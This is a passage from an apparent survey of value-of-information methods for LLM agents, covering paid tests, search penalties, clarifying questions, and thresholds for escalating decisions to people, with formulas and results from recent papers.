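In the third task, the model writes code to answer a question about a data file without knowing the file's format. The columns may be separated by commas, semicolons or tabs, the quotation marks may be single or double, and there may be an extra row at the top. The model can pay for a test that reveals one of these three features, or it can guess the format, run its code and see the result. The filename gives hints about the format, so tabs are more likely if the name contains "tsv".

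Here the best order depends on how much running code reduces the reward compared with running a test. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and the most likely guess about each feature is right 67% of the time, so all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Suppose also that a failed run reveals only that something was wrong, after which the model runs all three tests. If each code run multiplies the reward by about 0.89, so that two runs reduce it as much as one test, the expected reward is about 0.56 for running code first and 0.46 for testing everything first. If each code run multiplies the reward by about 0.41, as much as four tests would, testing first is better, at 0.21 against 0.18.

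Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 1,400 such tasks to maximize the discounted reward. It learned to always run a test before its first attempt at the code, regardless of their relative cost. A second version was trained on the same tasks, but with probabilities for each feature in its prompt. These came from a tiny separate model trained to predict formats from filenames. This version sometimes ran its code first, and did so more often when running code cost less relative to testing. On 300 new tasks, each at four cost ratios, its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the version without the probabilities.

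That is a 3.5% gain, and it comes from only part of the cost range. The table shows how much more the version with probabilities earned than three alternatives. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Cost of running code, in tests | Than always testing first | Than always running code first | Than reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.085** | 0.015 | **0.022** |
| 1 | **0.051** | 0.006 | **0.012** |
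| 2 | **0.017** | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 4 | −0.002 | **0.029** | −0.001 |

At every cost ratio, one of the two fixed rules did about as well as the trained model. A designer who knows the costs in advance could choose the better rule, as in the simulated fitness programme. The trained model is useful when costs vary from task to task, because it can switch between the rules by itself.

The gain also depends on the quality of the probabilities. With no probabilities in its prompt, the model earned an average reward of 0.259. It earned only 0.251 when Ding and colleagues swapped the probabilities of right and wrong options in 40% of cases, and the same when they gave all options equal probabilities. The reward fell furthest, to 0.203, when the prompt put 95% on a wrong option each time. The model then ran its code 2.26 times per task instead of 1.46.

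### Charging a model for each search

With the right reward and starting point, reinforcement learning can do more than the file-reading result suggests. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained models, mostly Qwen2.5-3B, to answer factual questions with a penalty for searching. During training, the model makes several attempts at each question, and an attempt loses reward only if it searches more often than the correct attempt with the fewest searches. A single search therefore carries no penalty when no attempt succeeded without one.

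The size of the penalty determined what the model learned. Under a lenient version, an attempt that searched once when memory would have been enough kept 90% of its reward. The model then searched almost every time on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. This is more rational than it looks, because a model that is right 90% of the time after a search would still expect 81% of the full reward under this penalty. It should therefore rely on memory only when it is more than 81% sure.

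Under a strict version, such an attempt earned no reward. The model then answered 36% of the questions from memory, and its overall accuracy was 56.4%, about 2.5 points lower than a model that always searched. It chose those questions well, since 57% of its answers from memory were right, compared with 26% for a model that had to answer everything from memory. Gul and colleagues also took the search tool away and counted every attempt to search as "I don't know". The model declined to answer 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and about 19% of those that the original model always got right.

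A harsh penalty can also stop a model from searching at all. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require two facts from different pages, the strict penalty alone produced a model that never searched and answered 27% of questions correctly. An agent that never searches can't learn how much reward searching would bring, which is the exploration problem from the section on learning. Gul and colleagues avoided this by first training the model on 1,000 examples per set of questions, with a random number of searches in each. About 35% of these examples ended in wrong answers, so they helped mainly by adding variety. After this training, the same penalty produced 53% accuracy with an average of 1.1 searches.

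When each request for help returned the correct answer, the models failed in the opposite way. Every version learned within 50 training steps to ask every time, even under the strict penalty. Always asking was easy to discover and earned high reward early in training, so the models never found the better policy of asking only when they needed help.

In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model pays to inspect options and then picks one. Before training, it inspected all 14 options at a total cost of 134 and chose one worth 93.29, for a net loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections that cost 27 and chose the same option, for a net gain of 66.29. Because the choice was the same, the improvement came entirely from spending less on inspections, though this is a single pair of runs chosen as an illustration.

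### Larger models and a broken search tool

All these training results come from small models. Tests from the second half of 2026 include larger commercial models, though not the newest. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The agents had eight actions to answer each question and a search tool that sometimes stopped working and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects.

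When asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

Continuing instead of answering could have been reasonable, since the original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the prompt included both facts, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth action to answer and made about twice as many searches with a failing tool, with no more success.

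Telling the models about a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, didn't fix this either. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still waited for the deadline, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what its searches had returned. Haiku's success was still close to the best that any version of it achieved, so a good score doesn't show that an agent is weighing its evidence.

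Zhang and colleagues tested what an agent's stopping depends on by comparing decisions at the same step. An agent that tracks whether its source has failed should be more likely to stop after seeing only useless results than after seeing at least one useful result. Without help, all four general-purpose open models did the reverse. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that behaved partly as it should, with a difference of 12 percentage points on a similar comparison.

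The remedy that worked was a rule in the surrounding program that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results it judged useless. The rule is a simple relative of Wald's sequential test. When the tool never worked, the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 0.40 to 0.51. Across all conditions, including those where the tool recovered, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.50 to 0.60, while Claude Sonnet 5's gain was too small to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The threshold of five suits tools that recover after at most three failures, as the recovering tools here did. A tool that takes longer to recover would need a higher threshold.

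More thinking doesn't reliably help. In Ding and colleagues' PopQA test, thinking reduced retrieval from 97.7% of questions to 61.4%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, thinking made the open model Qwen3-32B answer from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was broken. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the same model had already given up on 47% of questions, answering them before it saw any real result. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that models searched unnecessarily more often as reasoning effort increased. It also reports that access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% less accurate at declining unanswerable ones.

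### Responding to budgets and stakes

A broken tool tests whether an agent can stop. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether an agent will pay for an expensive observation it needs. The agents see a price list, with a keyword search at 18 units, reading a document at 22 and a "deep research" tool at 260. In 115 tasks, only deep research can find the answer, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used deep research with a budget of 202, which was too small to cover this. It used deep research once with a budget of 370 and three times with a budget of 644. In most runs it called no tool at all.

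Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error on 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve. It used deep research in 1.4% of them with budgets of 90 and 240, and in 19.4% with a budget of 480, the only one large enough to pay for it. The larger budget made deep research affordable but no more informative, so the agent should have ignored the change. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks in a different version of the test, but that version didn't record which priced actions they chose, so their scores can't be used to judge whether they spent well.

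Some larger models do respond to costs and stakes in the right direction. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), agents could inspect safety evidence at a cost before they acted. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. Agents inspected more often when the possible harm was more severe and generally less often when inspection cost more, as value-of-information theory predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 barely varied, inspecting nearly every time at every cost.

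When the models found evidence that called for a halt, o3 responded correctly in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 93.8%, and the two Claude models in all cases. An agent that skips the inspection can't act on what it would have found, but a low overall rate like o3's is a fault only to the extent that the skipped inspections were worth making.

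## When is a question worth interrupting the user?

Some facts aren't in any file or database. A user who asks an agent to book a flight to London may never have written down whether price matters more than arrival time, so the agent can only guess or ask. An agent asks a *clarifying question* to get a missing fact or preference, but still makes the decision itself. Asking is a form of observation that takes the user's time.

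### Ask or commit

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the formula for the value of a single observation to such questions, with a language model supplying the numbers. At each turn the agent does the following:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so that the program can list every possible answer.
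3. For each question, the model predicts what the user would answer under each possible intention, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn, prompts the model for new probabilities, and finds the expected reward of the best action.
5. From these figures it calculates each question's value of information, then subtracts the cost of a question, c. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to an action.

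Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In two guessing games, the agent identifies one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the third task, it sees five of a user's past flight choices and predicts which of three new flights they will prefer. In the fourth, it shops online for a user whose request leaves out details such as size or colour. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold.

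The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on the two guessing games combined. The scores match a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Method | Questions per animal game | Score at c = 0.01 | Score at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 10 questions | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Ask 20 questions (10 for a diagnosis) | 20 | **14.40** | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 8.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
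| Value of information | 11.5–11.8 | 14.14 | **9.07** |

Dong and colleagues highlight their method's score of 14.14 against 11.49, the best result for a confidence threshold. But always asking 20 questions scored higher than both when the penalty per question was low. Dong and colleagues also report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, yet their tables show at least four losses. One is the loss to always asking 20 questions, and another is on the shopping task at c = 0.05, where the method scored 0.52 with GPT-4.1 and never asking scored 0.54. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method also lost to the best baseline on the guessing games at c = 0.10 and c = 0.20.

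The value rule's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. The best baseline depends on the task and the penalty for each question, so a designer has to run every baseline to find it. The value rule came close to the best baseline in most conditions without that search, and it sometimes did clearly better, by up to 1.36 points. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned the same reward with an average of 1.5 questions under the value rule as it did with a fixed four.

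The value rule also takes the stakes into account. In two example dialogues at c = 0.05, an agent using the rule stopped asking about an animal after 8 questions, while an agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to the 17th. In the diagnosis dialogue, the threshold agent would have stopped at the 9th question with a wrong answer, while the agent using the value rule continued to the 13th and answered correctly.

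### Two errors that offset each other

The method looks only one question ahead, which should make it fail at the animal game. A guess among 100 equally likely animals is right 1% of the time. A yes-or-no question that halves the list raises this to 2%, so the question is worth 0.01. At c = 0.05, an agent that calculated this correctly would never ask its first question, even though seven such questions would identify the animal for a total of 0.35. The myopic rule failed at the tiger problem in the same way.

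But with that penalty per question, GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per game and found the animal 74% of the time, so it must have overestimated what each question was worth. The error probably comes from step 4, where the model estimates new probabilities from scratch instead of updating the old ones by Bayes' rule. In the animal dialogue, the program valued a question at 0.26 when the model's stated confidence in its best guess was 5%. If the probabilities are consistent, a question with two possible answers can at most double the chance of a right guess, and one with three (yes, no or maybe) can at most triple it. The question could therefore raise that chance from 5% to at most 15%, a gain of 0.10, unless the belief used in the calculation was far more concentrated than the stated confidence.

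So the overestimate probably kept the agent asking when a correct one-step calculation would have stopped it. This is an unreliable way to get good results, because the overestimate need not match the error from looking only one step ahead. When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 and would have scored higher by asking nothing.

Good's theorem gives no guarantee here either, because it requires the beliefs after each possible answer to average out to the belief before the question, and a model that re-estimates its beliefs may not meet this condition. Suppose a model gives two options 50% each and becomes 80% sure of one or the other after any answer. The program will then value an irrelevant question at 0.3 times the reward. Dong and colleagues compared the model's top probability with how often it was right, and found reasonable calibration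 for animals but worse for diseases, where the reward was ten times as large. That comparison tests each belief separately, so it can't detect this kind of inconsistency.

### What an answer costs the user

The method also needs someone to supply c. Dong and colleagues use the same value for every question, and acknowledge that this is only a first approximation to the effort of answering. Questions can differ greatly in how much effort they take to answer and how much the user resents them.

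*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) proposes a more detailed penalty for questions. Each question adds 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could look it up, the task doesn't need it, or the user can't answer it. A language model assigns these scores. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they judged that one took more effort than the other, their judgment matched the score 75% of the time.

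Across eight models and four customer service domains, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut this cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. A simple cap therefore removes many low-value questions, although it can also block a good one. In a further test, having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by another 13%, with little loss of reward. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of cost as any other model.

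None of this settles how much reward one unit of attention is worth. Zhang and colleagues treat that value as different for each user, and report reward and attention cost separately. On average, the caps lowered reward by 4.7 points and attention cost by 15.8 points, each on a 100-point scale. A user who values one point of attention at about 0.3 points of reward would be indifferent between having the caps and not having them.

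The value of asking also depends on what happens if the agent guesses wrong. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, the right response is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the agent gets only one attempt, acting immediately is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong response, and the correction also subtracts only 0.1, acting first is worth 0.95 because half of the responses will need no correction. Acting first therefore makes sense for drafting an email, but not for deleting a folder, which the user may be unable to restore.

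*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its method, REVOIR. REVOIR simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct an action, then chooses the option with the higher net value. It too looks only one step ahead. On a household planning task where corrections weren't available, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions on that task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. When users could easily correct the agent, REVOIR often acted first. General-purpose reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

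### Training models to gain information

These methods calculate the value of each question while the agent runs, which takes many model calls. The alternative is to train a model to ask well. Two recent approaches do this with a reward based on information gain, which can favor questions that reduce uncertainty without improving the agent's decision.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of another agent. The training program has access to the user's true goal as text. The reward for a question is how much its answer raises the average log-probability the model gives to each token of that text, and asking nothing earns zero.

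The trained questioner raised the average success rate of five different agents on retail and airline customer service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model nearly five times its size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate fell slightly to 23.0%. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so one agent's gain of 12 percentage points there amounts to about six more successful tasks. The Qwen3-8B agent succeeded on 18% of tasks when it received the user's full goal at the start, compared with 15.4% without it, so most of its failures were not due to missing information about the goal.

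The reward has no term for stakes or for the user's time. A detail that takes ten words to state counts about as much as any other ten words of the goal, whether it determines which ticket the agent buys or only how the user wants the confirmation phrased. Any question that raises the probability of the goal at all gets a higher reward than asking nothing. The number of questions stayed down because pointless exchanges tend to lower this probability.

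*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) develops CIGAsk for question answering. CIGAsk measures the gain on the correct answer, instead of the user's goal, by comparing the log-probability of that answer with and without the user's reply. This is closer to decision value, since a reply that leaves the answer unchanged gets little reward. A frozen copy of the model scores the questions so that the reward doesn't drift as the model learns. When the model under training scored its own questions, accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

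Information gain alone did not teach the model when to ask. It asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries until Li and colleagues added a separate bonus, which depends on whether a human annotator had labelled the query ambiguous:

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in this financial dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of its questions would go to users whose request was already clear.

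The bonus encourages this. If a query is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. The bonus therefore weighs unnecessary questions against missed ones in the same way for every query, no matter how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference more directly by adapting Dong and colleagues' method so that the agent asked whenever a question's estimated information gain exceeded a threshold. Compared with unlimited asking, attention cost rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.7, and reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4. This is evidence against the information-gain version of the rule, but it doesn't test the original.

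### Which missing facts change the plan?

To measure whether agents ask about the right things, a researcher needs to know what each answer was worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent's records are incomplete or out of date. An operator knows today's facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

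An optimisation program, or solver, works out how much it can hurt to leave each fact unknown. It first gives every plan a loss, ℓ. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The *regret* of not knowing fact h is then

Δ = minₓ max { ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h) }

where x runs over all plans. This is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether h holds. Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but a road closure would make 110 km the shortest. The 100 km route has a loss of 1 if the road is closed. The 110 km route works in both cases and loses at most 10%, so the regret is 0.10.

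If the same plan is best whatever the answer is, the regret is zero, even if the fact sounds important. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it gains nothing. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two shared-ride vehicles, the first must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has zero regret by itself and 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts.

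As a control, Tang and colleagues pair many of the relevant facts with a "twin", a similar fact that is about another object and doesn't affect the best plan. The twin of the first vehicle's deadline is a 10:40 deadline for the second vehicle. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that reasons about its plan should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

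| Model | Loss with all facts given | Loss when it has to ask | Relevant facts it asked about | Twins it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2% | 0% |

The losses are for the first plan each model submitted. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly with full information, but when it had to ask, 58% of its first plans couldn't be carried out. It had the strongest preference for relevant facts, at 12 percentage points, but even this preference nearly disappeared on 17 larger tasks. There it asked 11.2 questions per task, and the operator told it 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash asked hardly any questions.

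These agents had a solver, so before asking, they could have tested which assumptions their plan depended on. As a baseline for future work, Tang and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks its questions by regret. Such an agent would also need to consider how likely a fact is and how much the question burdens the user, because regret measures neither. A road closure, for example, has the same regret whether its probability is high or one in a million.

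The benchmark also shows that simulated users can be more informative than real ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated operator. A method that simulates its user, as REVOIR does, can therefore overestimate what a correction will reveal and act when it should have asked. For the results above, Tang and colleagues used a simulated operator adjusted to match the human replies.

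### One person, several agents

A person who runs several agents at once can become the bottleneck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question per period.

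Consider first a single agent that has finished all its other work. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact at all. If the records contain it with probability p, and a search finds a recorded fact with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 0.30 on the first search to 0.21, 0.14, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 on the next five. The best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when the agent submits its question, and the other when it stops searching while the question is pending.

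In the paper's example, each period of delay and each answer carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search while a question is pending avoids the answer and an average wait of two periods, for a total saving of 3. The agent should therefore keep searching until its chance of success drops below 0.1/3, which happens after five failures.

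When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failure if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would with a question already pending, because a successful search would still avoid the notification.

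One might expect an agent with other work to do to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a notification costs 1, the other costs stay the same, the records contain the fact with probability 0.5, and one search settles whether they do. The expected total costs are:

| Other work left | Search first | Ask immediately |
|---|---|---|
| None | **3.10** | 3.30 |
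| One period | 3.60 | **3.55** |

Searching takes up a period in which the agent could have worked, but the agent can keep working while the person answers. The extra task therefore adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking. The probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The saving is only 0.05 here, but the increase in answers is common. When agents could search repeatedly, one more period of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

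The stage of the task also matters outside this model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) injected clarifications at different points in long tasks and found that their value depended on both what information was missing and when it arrived.

When several agents share one person, each answer delays every other question in the queue, so c depends on who else is waiting. If the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing without an answer, the one served second waits two extra periods on average. A third question can also change which of two others the person should answer first. In one example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. The person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first and let A's agent search the records,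 because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

Wang and colleagues approximate the best policy by calculating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the approximation came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18–31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking or searching once before asking.

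They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents on procurement tasks, where a scripted person was available in a quarter of the periods and searches were expensive. A policy that considered each agent separately never searched, because one search wasn't worth its cost to a single agent. The coordinated policy searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4. It cost 11% less on average, though results varied widely across the ten sets. Unlike Dong and colleagues' agent, the agents in this model can't guess. They must find or receive the missing fact before they can finish, and every answer they get is correct.

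## When should an agent hand a decision to a person?

Instead of asking a clarifying question, an agent can hand the whole decision to a person or a more capable system, which is called *escalation*. A bank's agent might decide most loan applications alone and pass the doubtful ones to a loan officer. The officer's time costs money, so the agent needs a rule for how much doubt justifies escalation.

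### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the cost of the labour in a handover. Suppose for now that the officer is always right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, and handing over costs c_l in every case. Handing over is cheaper when

(1 − p) c_w > c_l, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error costs $200 and a handover costs $50, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 50/200 = 75%. An agent that is 70% sure expects to lose $60 by acting, so it should hand over. At 80% it expects to lose $40, so it should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% when an error costs twice as much as a handover and 98% when it costs fifty times as much.

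The cost of a handover is the easier one to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a rule of this kind to content moderation, calculates it as the time reviewers spend multiplied by their hourly pay.

The rule also needs an accurate p. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that any constant bias in p, upward or downward, raises the expected cost. An agent that overestimates p by 15 points and uses the 75% threshold will act whenever its true chance of being right is at least 60%. Small biases add little cost because they change the decision only when acting and handing over cost nearly the same. If the true p is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a 5-point bias adds $0.50 per decision in the loan example, and a 15-point bias adds $4.50.

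### When one kind of error is worse

A single c_w gives every error the same cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a model that predicts each day whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. If the expert is always right, the model should hand a "safe" prediction to the expert when it is less than 99% sure, and a "too warm" prediction when it is less than 67% sure.

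With costs this unequal, the model can also raise the alarm itself whenever there is even a small chance of warm water. Always choosing the more likely answer cost about 2.6 per day. A rule that allowed for the unequal costs reduced this to 0.596 without a reviewer. Adding a perfect reviewer and a learned estimate of the model's errors lowered it only slightly, to 0.567, although the reviewer had to check 44% of days. A simpler handover rule based on the model's own confidence did better, at 0.416 with 31% of days reviewed.

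So the agent should compare handing over the decision with the best action it could take on its own, which may not be the action that matches its most likely guess. In the folder example, the agent leaves the folder alone even though it is probably unused.

### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the person decides correctly with probability q. A handover then costs c_l + (1 − q)c_w on average, and the agent should hand over when

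p < q − c_l/c_w

If an error is four times as bad as a handover, the threshold falls from 75% for a perfect person to 65% for one who is right 90% of the time, and to 50% for one who is right 75% of the time. A well-calibrated agent's better guess on a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the agent should never hand such a question to that last person.

Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases handed over. The model was right on 93.05% of those cases, slightly above its overall accuracy of 92.7%, because the rule handed over cases where a mistake would be serious as well as cases where a mistake was likely. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

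When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, the daily cost was 1.994 if the rule assumed they were perfect and 1.563 if it allowed for their errors. Both were far above the cautious automatic rule's 0.596, so raising more alarms without consulting anyone would have been better.

The value of q can also vary from case to case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the diagnosis even when its confidence is low.

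Training a model to take the person's strengths into account is called *learning to defer*. It extends C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer, which assumes the same penalty for every refusal. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train the classifier and the handover rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. If only accuracy counts, the ideal rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies handovers to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, discards candidate actions in which the model's confidence is below a cut-off and asks a person unless exactly one remains. It sets the cut-off from 400 labelled examples to guarantee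 a chosen success rate, such as 85%, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the examples and that the person always helps correctly. It also treats all failures alike, whether the robot misplaces a block or microwaves a metal bowl.

### Reading a threshold from behaviour

Researchers can infer a language model's threshold for handing a decision to a person from its choices. DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models yes-or-no decisions from large datasets of human behaviour. The models had to predict whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether readers found a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a separate check.

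Each case came with a statistic, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

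The last column below, calculated from the basic rule, shows how many times worse an error would have to be than a handover to justify that threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
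| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy, so no cost ratio could justify that threshold. The thresholds of the two Qwen models differ by 25 points, and those of the two GPT-5 models by 38. The larger Qwen model has the higher threshold, but the larger GPT-5 model has the lower one, so a designer can't predict the threshold from model size.

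Most of the thresholds are defaults rather than mistakes, because these prompts didn't say what an error or a handover costs. A company that switches models could therefore unintentionally change how much work reaches its staff. The single figure also leaves out some inconsistency, since several models' escalation rates rose and fell as the stated accuracy increased.

DiSorbo and Ju then removed the stated accuracy, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. They inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases, and had also escalated 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

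A model's self-estimates can be accurate on average but far off in particular conditions. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition. Such a model would hand over many loans it could decide itself and act on many comments it should leave to a person.

The inference is indirect, because removing a number from a prompt may change a model's behaviour for reasons other than its confidence. If an escalation curve rises and falls, one escalation rate can also match several accuracies. The figure of 201 is therefore good evidence that the models' escalation doesn't track their accuracy, but weaker evidence about their confidence.

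### Following the rule and knowing p

DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
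| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is a weak baseline, because a model can't apply a cost ratio it hasn't seen. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer, because both prompts state the costs. In that comparison, reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini. The scores count every wrong choice equally, even though acting at a stated accuracy of 74% has an expected cost only 4% higher than escalating.

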